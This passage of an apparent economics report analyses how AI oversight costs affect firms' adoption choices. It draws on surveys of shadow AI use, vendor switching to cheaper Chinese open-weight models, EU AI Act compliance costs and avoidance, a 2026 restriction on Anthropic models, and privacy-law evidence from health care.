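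Managers also bypass reviews for whole projects. In September, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey on how companies oversee AI. The respondents were 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion, and 98% of the companies had a formal AI policy (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Of the AI decision-makers, 47% knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance processes*).

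This is better evidence of motive than most surveys of shadow AI, because respondents directly linked bypassing to speed. It is weak evidence of how often bypassing happens, because a company that skipped one review to meet a deadline counts the same as one that skips reviews every month, and the margin of error is about seven percentage points. Some of the reported bypassing may also have been exceptions that executives had the authority to grant. EY sells assurance services, so it benefits from a finding that companies neglect their own controls.

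In an earlier EY poll of 500 business leaders in the American technology industry, from February 2026, 85% put releasing products quickly ahead of AI governance, according to CIO Dive. That figure reflects stated priorities, whereas the 47% refers to something companies had done.

### Slow approval, or something else?

Employees may turn to shadow AI because approval is slow, the approved tool is poor, there is no approved tool or the policy is unclear. Only slow approval is always a cost of oversight. The approved tool may be poor because of restrictions or because it is a cheap product. There may be no approved tool because one is stuck in review or because nobody tried to buy one. An unclear policy usually means that the firm has done too little governance. Surveys that report only how many people use shadow AI don't separate these causes.

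The Cybernews results at least give a rough idea of how many employees lacked approved AI tools and how many had inadequate ones. 52% of employees said their employer provided approved tools, so up to 48% had none, though some of these may have had one without knowing it. Only 33% said the approved tools fully met their needs. If that means 33% of all employees, another 19% had inadequate tools. If it means 33% of those with approved tools, 35% of all employees had inadequate ones. Either way, more employees lacked approved tools than had inadequate ones.

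Only 10% of them said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI, while 23% said there was no official policy, 16% didn't know whether there was one and 16% said the company actively encouraged such use. More than half of the employees who used shadow AI said their direct managers knew about it and supported it, so fear of a harsh rule can't have mattered much to them. In TrustedTech's survey, about 14% of employees didn't know whether the AI tools they used at work were approved, so they may not have realised they had a choice to make.

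Quality matters to employees who have company AI. Gartner found that those who also used personal tools were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only company tools. Personal tools may well be better, but enthusiastic employees are also likely to try more tools and get more out of each. Communications of the ACM's *The Real, Significant Threat of Shadow AI* cites a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, in which 35% of employees paid out of their own pockets for generative AI tools they used at work. People rarely spend their own money on a work tool unless they expect it to be noticeably more useful than what they have.

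Software costs may also lead some firms to limit access to AI tools. In BlackFog's survey, 34% of respondents used free versions of tools their company had approved. Faster approval wouldn't help these employees, whose employers may not have bought them licences. It also wouldn't help TrustedTech's respondents, who said they would probably turn to personal tools if their employer restricted access because of rising software costs.

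The evidence on slow approval is mostly indirect. Doug Ross of the consultancy Capgemini told Communications of the ACM that new tools keep coming out while firms are still reviewing an earlier one. Managers often complain about delay. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. But none of these surveys compares the use of unapproved AI tools at firms that take two weeks to approve a tool with their use at firms that take six months.

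### What happened when the rules changed

The clearest case of slow approval increasing the use of unapproved AI tools comes from a global financial company. In *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet draw on 2025 interviews with 17 of the company's leaders and call it FinCo. When generative AI appeared in late 2022, employees began using unapproved tools to draft messages to clients and summarise reports. Alarmed executives responded with a comprehensive AI policy, which took almost a year and involved hundreds of people. New regional committees reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals monthly, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones quarterly.

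At FinCo, a low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data waited six months for approval. The company had also built a secure internal chatbot that blocked outgoing internet traffic, recorded conversations and masked personal information, but employees still needed permission from both the legal team and a review committee to use it. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and vendors began pitching directly to business managers who couldn't get approval. According to van der Meulen and colleagues, unapproved AI use became more widespread than it had been before the new rules, and the board ordered a redesign.

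FinCo matches the table's example of a stricter rule that increases shadow AI. The sign-offs for the secure chatbot were especially damaging because they discouraged staff from using the safest option. But AI became more popular almost everywhere during those years, so unapproved use might have grown at FinCo under a lighter policy too. The researchers interviewed leaders rather than measuring employees' use, and they use the case to support their own proposal for lighter governance. The case shows that slow approval can drive employees to unapproved tools, but not how often this happens.

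Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return later that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found tentative signs that Italians quickly turned to virtual private networks and encrypted routing, which can disguise a user's location. This suggests that blocking a website stops only some of its users. But the block came from a national authority, not an employer, so it doesn't measure how employees respond to the threat of losing their jobs (*P* in the formula was close to zero).

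Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared the work of more than 36,000 software developers in Italy and three other European countries. During the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italian developers became about 10% more likely to produce something. Experienced developers' total output didn't systematically change, though they resolved fewer reported problems over a longer period. The less experienced developers may have been losing time to faulty code from ChatGPT. Today's tools are far better, so the result is a poor guide to how a ban would affect output now. But it suggests that employees can overestimate *u*, just as the developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

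In TrustedTech's survey, nearly a third of employees said they would continue using AI even if their employer banned it and might discipline them. If everyone did as they said, a ban would stop about two-thirds of employees, which is less alarming than the headlines suggest. Teramind puts the share who would continue at 48%, but without the same mention of discipline. Both figures reflect stated intentions rather than behaviour, and fewer people may take the risk once they see a colleague punished.

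The best evidence on approved tools comes from Netskope, which sells security software and records which online services its customers' employees use. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) reports that between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both kinds of account rose from 4% to 9%.

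Although the percentage of AI users with personal accounts fell, their number rose, because the total number of AI users in the average organisation tripled. An organisation with 100 AI users at the start would have had 78 with personal accounts. A year later it would have had 300 users, 141 of them with personal accounts, an increase of about 80% in personal account users. The number using only company accounts would have risen from 21 to 159. Company accounts seem to have attracted most of the new users without reducing the number who used personal ones.

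Netskope's figures also cast doubt on how far Gartner's 88% applies. Of the people who used a company account in late 2025, only about 15% also used a personal account (9 ÷ 62). Netskope records only traffic its software can detect, so it misses chatbot use on private phones, and Gartner asked about access to company AI rather than use of it. Even so, the gap between 15% and 88% is wide enough that survey answers such as "I use personal tools" probably include a lot of occasional use.

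Firms often introduce a company account and block other services at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether approved tools replace shadow AI. Nine in ten organisations in Netskope's data blocked at least some AI apps. Netskope calls the blocks very effective because the average organisation went from using six AI apps to using eight while the number Netskope tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600. This is a weak argument, since few employees would have tried hundreds of new apps anyway. A firm could better test the effect of company accounts by giving them to randomly chosen departments a few months before the others, leaving the blocks unchanged and comparing how many people in each group kept using personal accounts.

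### The $670,000 breach

Organisations with high levels of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per data breach on average, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which analyses data collected by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The difference equals about 15% of the global average cost of $4.44 million. Many articles on shadow AI state that it adds this amount to the cost of a breach.

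This is a correlation. A firm that doesn't know which AI tools its employees use may also be slow to install security updates or notice an intruder, and either would make a breach more expensive even if nobody had used a chatbot. Some reports treat the correlation as causal. The Journal of Accountancy, for instance, describes the $670,000 as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI compared with one caused by approved AI, which is not the comparison IBM made.

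Even if shadow AI caused the whole $670,000 difference in cost per breach, a firm with a 3% chance of a breach in a given year would expect to lose about $20,000 a year from that difference. Shadow AI may also make breaches more likely, but a study that covers only breached organisations can't measure that.

In IBM's 2026 study, the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled to 43%, according to TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks*. IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. AI use was growing quickly in those months, so more incidents would have involved shadow AI even if it had become no more dangerous.

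Netskope's records show more directly what employees do with data. The average organisation detected 223 incidents a month of employees sending data to AI apps against its policies, twice as many as a year earlier. Of these violations, 42% involved source code and 32% involved regulated data, such as health or financial records. The number of AI users tripled, so detected incidents per user fell by about a third. Employees may have become more careful, or company accounts may have made some uses legitimate. But half of the organisations had no enforceable data protection policy for AI apps, and organisations that don't check what employees upload won't detect violations.

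## Do oversight costs push firms towards less governed vendors?

Oversight costs seem to have pushed few firms towards less governed AI vendors so far. Many American companies began using Chinese open-weight models in 2026, but low prices are enough to explain most of that. Anyone can download and run these models, so their developers can't monitor or stop their use, and whoever runs them can remove their built-in restrictions. An American firm would also struggle to hold a Chinese developer to account in court. The models are less governed in these senses, but they don't necessarily make more mistakes or leak more data.

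### The firm's choice

A firm gains from switching vendors if

S > G + E

Here *S* is the yearly price saving, *G* is the added cost of governing the new vendor, and *E* is the added loss the firm expects from failures such as leaks and wrong answers. *G* is negative if the new vendor needs less oversight or imposes fewer restrictions. The formula assumes both vendors' models are equally useful.

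Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year for AI, and another vendor charges 80% less. Switching saves $800,000, but the new vendor requires $150,000 more in checks and adds a 3% chance of a $10 million failure, an expected loss of $300,000. The firm still gains $350,000. Governance is a reason not to switch here, but the firm switches anyway, as it would for any discount above 45%. A move to a less governed vendor is therefore not evidence that the firm wanted to escape oversight.

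Oversight costs can lead a firm to switch vendors when prices are similar. A less governed vendor might charge the same price and save the firm $200,000 in paperwork and blocked requests, but add $300,000 in expected losses. A firm that bears all of those losses would stay with its current vendor. But if half would fall on customers who can't recover them, the firm counts only $150,000 and switches.

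Firms can also move only some of their work. If routine tasks make up $750,000 of the bill but only $50,000 of the added expected loss, a firm would gain $400,000 by moving only those tasks, more than it would gain by moving everything.

| Case | Price saving | Added governance cost | Added expected loss | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New vendor 80% cheaper | $800,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $350,000 |
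| Same price, less oversight, firm bears all losses | $0 | −$200,000 | $300,000 | −$100,000 |
| Same price, less oversight, firm bears half the losses | $0 | −$200,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| New vendor 80% cheaper, only routine work moves | $600,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 |

### Websites and mortgage lenders

The GDPR made firms more selective about vendors, at least for a while. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018. Such vendors place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and many receive visitors' personal data. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly benefiting Google and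 Facebook.

An earlier version, *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), explains the cuts with a model in which the risk of a fine works like a tax:

Expected profit = (1 − φ − 0.04α)R − payments to vendors

*R* is the website's revenue, *φ* is the share of revenue it spends on making what it sells, and *α* is its estimate of its chance of a fine, which can be up to 4% of revenue. As *α* rises, the website keeps less of the revenue each vendor brings in, so it first drops the vendors with the highest costs, which are also the smallest.

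The model predicts the right direction, but probably for the wrong reason. For a publisher, a 10% chance of the maximum fine is equivalent to a tax of 0.4% of revenue, which seems too small to cause a 15% cut. The model also assumes that a website's chance of a fine is the same whether it uses two vendors or twenty. More plausibly, each vendor adds some legal risk, and websites dropped the vendors they needed least.

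By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels overall, though the effect persisted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely. Regulators hadn't fined any websites over their vendors that year, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites came to expect less enforcement. If so, a law keeps firms away from risky vendors only while they expect regulators to enforce it.

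*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google gained market share, while other vendors lost share or stayed level. Websites cut ties with vendors outside the EU more than with those inside it, yet European vendors gained no share. Google is American and had its own disputes with privacy regulators, so good governance alone doesn't explain why websites kept it. It was also large, useful and likely to have strong legal support.

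American mortgage lending, by contrast, shifted towards less regulated lenders after the financial crisis. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) studied lenders that take no deposits and therefore escape many banking rules. These lenders' share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Banks retreated most in areas where new rules constrained them most, and the less regulated lenders filled part of the gap. In the study's model, regulation accounts for about 60% of the growth and technology for about 30%. The online lenders in this group charged slightly higher interest rates, so low prices don't explain their rise.

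Liability accounts for much of the difference between the two cases. A website remains responsible for what happens to its visitors' data. Peukert and colleagues note that the EU's highest court has held websites jointly responsible with a vendor even if they can't control what data the vendor receives. A home buyer, by contrast, isn't liable if the lender holds too little capital.

The less regulated mortgage lenders could also lawfully serve the same customers as the banks. European websites had no less regulated vendors they could lawfully switch to, because the GDPR covers vendors anywhere in the world that handle EU residents' data for them. Choosing a vendor outside the EU could add work, because the website had to ensure that the data would still be adequately protected abroad.

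If an AI vendor leaks the data of a firm's customers, the firm may have to answer for it. But a firm that uses a model to summarise invoices is unlikely to be liable for the developer's failure to test whether the model could help criminals write malware. Firms therefore probably care much more about where their data goes than about how thoroughly a developer tests its models. American firms can also lawfully use Chinese models. Washington considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

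### How much do American firms use Chinese models?

Published figures for the use of Chinese models range from about 6% to more than 60%, because some are shares of firms and others are shares of tokens, the fragments of text by which vendors bill AI use. The highest figures come from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens American companies used there in July 2026, or 63% by another estimate. A year earlier the share was below 10%.

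Ramp, the card and bill-payment company, treats whether a business pays for a model-serving platform such as OpenRouter as its best proxy for the use of open-weight and Chinese models. *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that, among businesses that paid for AI in July, 6.1% paid for such a platform. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the share a month later at 6.4%, or 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp. The proxy overstates the use of open-weight models in one respect, because these platforms also sell access to closed ones, but it misses firms that download a model and run it on their own machines.

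Other measures fall in between. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway that passes requests from customers' software to AI developers. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June but received less than 4% of spending. Their share of tokens reached a record 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports that the open-weight share at the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

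The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers in September. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that open-weight models had 19% of business use and 4% of spending. Menlo invests in Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, and benefits if closed models appear to be winning. But Vercel's records show almost the same share of spending for open-weight models.

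| Source | What it counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eWeek | Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 60–63% |
| Blake | Open-weight share of tokens at Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% |
| Vercel | Open-weight share of tokens on its gateway | June 2026 | 29% |
| Menlo Ventures | Open-weight share of American business use | September 2026 | 19% |
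| Ramp | AI-buying firms that pay for a model-serving platform | July 2026 | 6.1% |
| Menlo Ventures | Open-weight share of American business spending on models | September 2026 | 4% |

Open-weight models account for 19% of use but 4% of spending almost entirely because they are cheaper. The Chinese journalist 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives the Menlo report's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens would cost (19 × 0.13) ÷ (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70), or 4.2% of the total. Chinese models received 89% of the spending on open-weight models, or about 3.6% of all spending on models.

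The OpenRouter and Ramp figures are compatible too. Suppose 1,000 firms buy AI and use a billion tokens in total. Sixty-one firms send 200 million of those tokens through a platform, and 120 million go to Chinese models. The platform reports a Chinese share of 60%, although only 6.1% of the firms use it and Chinese models handle 12% of all tokens. At the prices above, Chinese models account for about 2.5% of spending. The 60% figure describes only the platform's customers, who go there partly to find cheap models.

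These customers use AI unusually heavily. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that the median firm using a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with $10.59 at the median AI-buying firm. For a firm with 100 employees, that is about $298,000 a year rather than $12,700. An 80% discount could save the heavy user up to $238,000 a year but the typical firm only about $10,000, and a legal and security review of a new vendor could easily cost that much. Since part of *G* is a fixed cost, oversight probably keeps many small buyers with their existing vendor.

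Of the heavy users, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so few have left American developers altogether. But customer counts can hide a large shift in spending. Ramp's lead economist reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If one of those businesses moved half its work to a Chinese model, it would still count as an Anthropic customer.

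### Price, data control and restrictions

Price is the motive executives mention most. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its two dozen or so employees. It then moved all its traffic to a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, Lindy's chief executive described the DeepSeek model as ten times cheaper. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half while its token use kept growing, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026).

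Coinbase's engineers access the models through an internal gateway. A gateway lets a firm log requests and block certain data with any model, so the firm can choose a less governed model without giving up its own controls.

Firms that stay with American vendors provide better evidence that price is the motive. In Ramp's records, cheaper standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic were driving the growth in token use in late summer, and some firms had set company-wide defaults that steered employees away from the most expensive models. A firm that switches from Anthropic's best model to a cheaper Anthropic model keeps the same vendor, so a wish to escape that vendor's rules can't explain the switch.

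Firms also seem to keep expensive models for work where mistakes would be serious. Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on Vercel's gateway in coding agents, back-office agents and app generation. The head of one software start-up told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth using if his team then spent two or three weeks fixing its mistakes. This matches the example in which a firm gains most by moving only its routine tasks.

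Data control is a weaker motive overall, though it may be decisive for some firms. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, says open models appeal to people who don't want to share company data (Sataua, 2026, *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*). A firm that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to anyone. The information company Thomson Reuters adapted an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba to review documents, a task it had previously given to Claude (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). Thomson Reuters emphasised lower cost and specialisation, so this case isn't purely about data.

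Oversight can push a firm towards an open-weight model for this reason. The hypothetical insurer's data protection officer, who wouldn't let a rented model read claims files, might approve the same use if the model ran on the insurer's own servers. To meet a stricter rule on data, the insurer would then have chosen a model that the developer has less control over, and its customers' files might be safer as a result.

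But much of the recorded use gives firms no such protection. Vercel's 29% counts only models that four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, served themselves through the gateway, so those customers were not keeping their data in-house. Other firms use American hosting companies, and NPR says this keeps their data in the United States. Snehal Antani, of the cybersecurity company Horizon3.ai, told Sataua that start-ups adopting cheap Chinese models risk exposing code and user data to foreign surveillance. That risk is much greater when a firm uses a developer's own service in China than when it runs the model on an American server, though hosting a model locally doesn't fix flaws in the model itself.

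There is even less evidence that vendors' restrictions drive firms away. None of the executives quoted by NPR, Nolan or Sataua, or in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, mentioned safety filters or terms of use as a reason for switching. They may not want to say in public that they prefer a model with fewer safeguards. But filters probably create little extra work for an ordinary firm. If a filter wrongly blocked 2% of the insurer's 10,000 replies a month, employees would have to write 200 letters themselves, which would take 20 hours at six minutes each. That is annoying but hardly a reason to change vendors. The same filter could block most of the work of a security company that analyses malicious code, so such firms would be the best place to look for switching caused by restrictions.

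Falling prices could help show whether firms switched to Chinese models to save money or to avoid restrictions. The average price per million tokens in Ramp's data fell by 41% between March and September, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices. As the price gap narrows, some firms that switched to save money should return, but those that left because of restrictions would have no reason to.

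### Running a model in-house

A firm that runs a model itself has to secure the servers, install updates, add any filters it wants, keep logs and respond when something goes wrong, which a vendor would otherwise do. Atalan gives $30,000 as an example of the hardware cost, about three times what an 80% discount would save the typical 100-person firm in a year. Staff time would add to that cost.

Building an AI system instead of buying a finished one can also add to a firm's legal duties. The EU AI Act places most duties on the "provider" of a system. Yew and colleagues explain that this includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. If the insurer downloaded an open-weight model and built its own system for pricing life insurance, it would be the provider and would have to do the testing and documentation the Act requires for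 high-risk systems.

The Act's exemption for open-source AI would not help the insurer, because it doesn't cover high-risk systems. A deployer can also become the provider by putting its own name on someone else's high-risk system, changing it substantially, or using a general-purpose system for a high-risk task, such as calculating health insurance premiums.

Hosting alone changes much less. If the insurer runs an unmodified model on its own servers to answer questions about policies, the assistant still isn't high-risk. The insurer would have more security work but would no longer have to negotiate with a model vendor about how long the vendor keeps customers' data. *G* could go up or down, depending on how expensive that negotiation had been.

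### Avoiding the AI Act without changing vendors

A firm that finds the AI Act too expensive may be able to reduce its legal duties instead of switching vendors. Yew and colleagues use the term "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In their example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that the rules didn't cover.

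A firm might first try to keep its system outside the Act's scope. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could have a person formally make each decision, then argue that the software only gives advice. This argument looks weak, because the Act's definition lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system. A firm could more safely replace the model with fixed rules written by people, which the Act doesn't treat as AI. The rules might be less accurate than the model, but they would be easier to check, so this kind of avoidance doesn't necessarily defeat the law's purpose.

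Firms could also use exemptions to avoid oversight. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, and a firm could keep calling a project research after it no longer qualifies. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. A firm might also argue that its system belongs in a less regulated category. The Act lets a developer decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. This option isn't available if the system profiles people.

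Adding human review to save on compliance reduces total costs only if each review is very short. Suppose the insurer's pricing system produces 10,000 quotes a month, and an employee spends two minutes on each one. At €32 an hour, this costs about €128,000 a year, more than four times the €29,277 that the EU's 2021 support study estimated for one high-risk system. At five seconds a quote, review costs about €5,300 a year, and at roughly 27 seconds it costs the same as the study's estimate. A firm that adds review purely to save on compliance therefore has a reason to make it so quick that the employee accepts whatever price the system produces.

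Nobody knows how common such avoidance will be. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of it and relied on examples from other laws, and the Act's heaviest duties don't apply yet. Moving the developer abroad would do little to avoid the Act, which also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. As with websites under the GDPR, much will depend on whether firms expect enforcement.

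### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

Firms may also leave a vendor because they fear losing access to its models. A test of this came in June 2026, when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and within four days it was receiving 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 sent to Claude Opus 4.8, an established model. An export-control directive took effect on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access to comply. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

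"Restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor," Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation platform Arena, says in Chan and O'Brien (2026), *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models come from*. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8, and the model's daily token use on Vercel's gateway grew about fiftyfold by the end of the month. But a cheap new model starting from almost no use would probably have grown quickly anyway.

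Anthropic didn't visibly lose customers. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, and by another 1.1 points in July, and it reached 44.8% in October. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, back to about its April level. Open-weight models' share of tokens on the gateway grew much more after the restriction ended than during it, rising from 28.4% on 24 June to 62% two months later. This timing fits poorly with a sudden move away from American vendors, though firms alarmed in June could have needed weeks to test an alternative.

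Some firms may have added a second vendor as insurance. The share of companies using only one AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June, according to Okta, which sells login-management software. But firms were already adding vendors before the restriction, and one month's change can't show how many did so because of it. Okta's figures also leave out the firms that can switch most easily, those that reach models through gateways and cloud providers.

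Fable 5 sold slowly after it returned, accounting for only 6% of the tokens that businesses on Ramp bought from Anthropic over about a month. Ramp attributes this to price, since Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's leading model at the time. That explanation fits the wider move to cheaper models, but the sales figures alone can't rule out that customers hesitated to depend on a model that had disappeared once.

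The restriction was a mild test of access risk because few firms could have come to depend on a model in four days, and Opus 4.8 remained available. Losing a model that had run a firm's claims system for a year would be far more disruptive. Choosing another American developer wouldn't have removed the risk, because OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, according to *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026).

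The risk of losing access to a model can still justify paying for a backup. At the rates assumed earlier, assessing a second vendor and testing ten tasks on its model would cost the insurer €19,000. If the insurer expects a 10% chance each year of losing its main model for 18 days, a backup that lasts a year pays for itself only if each lost day costs more than about €10,600. An insurer whose staff can answer letters by hand for three weeks probably wouldn't pay for the backup, but one that had dismissed those staff might.

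An open-weight model on the firm's own servers offers the strongest technical protection, because neither its developer nor a foreign government can switch it off, but the firm still faces legal risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States could impose sanctions on foreign models built with stolen American technology, according to eWeek. A firm that moved to a Chinese model to avoid one government restriction could then be subject to another.

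## Can safety controls speed adoption by building trust?

Safety controls can speed adoption when buyers worry about a risk they can't check for themselves and the controls give them good reason to worry less. The best evidence comes from American health care. Privacy laws there seem to have slowed the spread of electronic medical records, but consent rules helped networks for sharing those records in states that also offered incentives. The evidence for AI is weaker. Most people say assurance would make them trust AI more, but in experiments certificates and labels have barely changed what people choose.

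### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can be ruined when buyers can't judge quality, as when used-car buyers can't tell a sound car from a "lemon" with hidden faults. Buyers of AI can have the same problem. Suppose half of vendors are careful and half are careless. A careful vendor's system is worth €100,000 to a buyer and costs €80,000 to supply. A careless vendor's system leaks data and gives wrong answers more often, so it is worth only €40,000, and it costs €30,000 to supply.

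A buyer who can't tell careful vendors from careless ones will pay at most the average value, €70,000. Careful vendors would lose €10,000 on each sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only careless vendors remain and pay no more than €40,000. Careful vendors' sales stop, even though each would have created €20,000 of value.

A certificate can bring this trade back if it costs the careful vendor less than the €20,000 at stake and is hard for careless vendors to obtain. A careless vendor would pay up to €60,000 for a certificate, because it could then charge up to €100,000 instead of €40,000. If the certifier charges everyone €15,000 and asks few questions, every vendor will buy the certificate and buyers will again be unable to tell careful vendors from careless ones.

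Buyers must also care about the risk that the certificate covers. The two systems differ in value only because the buyer suffers when one fails. If a careful vendor instead spent its money on stopping criminals from using its model to write malware, most buyers would be no better off and wouldn't pay extra. Assurance does little to speed adoption when the harm falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality, even if the certificate is accurate.

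### Privacy laws and hospital records

Privacy laws could speed or slow hospitals' adoption of electronic records. Patients may accept the records more readily if the law protects their privacy, but the law also makes the records more expensive to share. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, Miller and Tucker (2008) combined data on the software that 2,910 American hospitals used with surveys of state law to find out which effect was stronger. By 2002, about half of the states had privacy laws that generally required hospitals to get a patient's permission before disclosing information to outsiders. Miller and Tucker concluded that these laws reduced the adoption of electronic records by 24%. Health Imaging's *Management Science*, a news report on the published version, gives the effect as 11% per three-year period, or 24% overall.

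The main reason seems to be that privacy laws made it harder for hospitals to exchange records. An electronic record is more useful if a specialist elsewhere can read it too. Miller and Tucker found that one hospital's adoption raised a neighbour's chance of adopting by about 7% in states without a privacy law, but they found no such effect in states with one. Neighbours' compatible software also had 32% less influence on a hospital's own choice where a privacy law applied.

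The 24% figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. In a simple comparison, hospitals in states with privacy laws were slightly more likely to have electronic records. But those states were also richer and more populous, which could have hidden a negative effect. Miller and Tucker looked for differences in law that came only from how much residents valued privacy. They measured this by how many people had signed up to the national "Do Not Call" list, which blocks telephone marketing, and by state opposition to a federal identity-card law. The fall in adoption appeared only in this second analysis, and it was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

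The method also assumes that a desire for privacy affects hospitals only through the law. That is doubtful, because patients who dislike marketing calls may also dislike electronic records, whatever the law. Such patients could account for some of the effect attributed to privacy laws. As a check, Miller and Tucker repeated the analysis for software that monitors patients in intensive care and found no significant effect. This makes it less likely that hospitals in privacy-minded states bought less technology of every kind. But hospitals rarely store or share the monitoring data, so patients had little reason to object to the software. Their objections could still have held back electronic records.

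The finding about neighbours is more useful for AI, because it shows which technologies a privacy law is likely to slow. A ban on sharing data between companies would hardly affect the hypothetical insurer's customer-service assistant, which works just as well if no other insurer has one. But the ban would remove most of the value of a system that detects fraud by comparing claims from many insurers.

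### When consent rules helped

Health information exchanges are networks that let otherwise unconnected hospitals and clinics share patients' records. By early 2016, 25 American states and the District of Columbia had passed laws to encourage these exchanges, protect patients' privacy or both. In *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016) compared the results and found that, among states that offered incentives, usually funding, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working exchanges.

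*Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care* (Simmons, 2016), a university press release on the study, reports that the number of exchanges rose 11% when privacy rules requiring consent were combined with financial incentives. Incentives alone had no measurable effect, and privacy rules alone reduced the number of exchanges. The study used half-yearly data from 2004 to 2009.

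As an invented example, suppose an exchange costs $10 million to build but is worth only $4 million to local hospitals, because many patients refuse to let them share records. A system for asking and recording consent costs another $4 million and reassures enough patients to raise the exchange's value to $7.5 million. The state can offer to pay half of all costs.

| State law | Value of the exchange | Cost to its operators | Gain |
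|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4m | $10m | −$6m |
| Consent rule only | $7.5m | $14m | −$6.5m |
| Funding only | $4m | $5m | −$1m |
| Consent rule and funding | $7.5m | $7m | $0.5m |

The consent rule creates $3.5 million of value but costs $4 million, so on its own it loses $500,000. Once the state pays half, operators pay only $2 million and the rule is worth having. Exchanges in states with both funding and a consent rule also reported fewer problems with patients' privacy concerns, which is consistent with this explanation. But states chose their own laws, and those that adopted both policies may have had hospitals that were already keen to cooperate. Their exchanges might also have grown under a simpler law.

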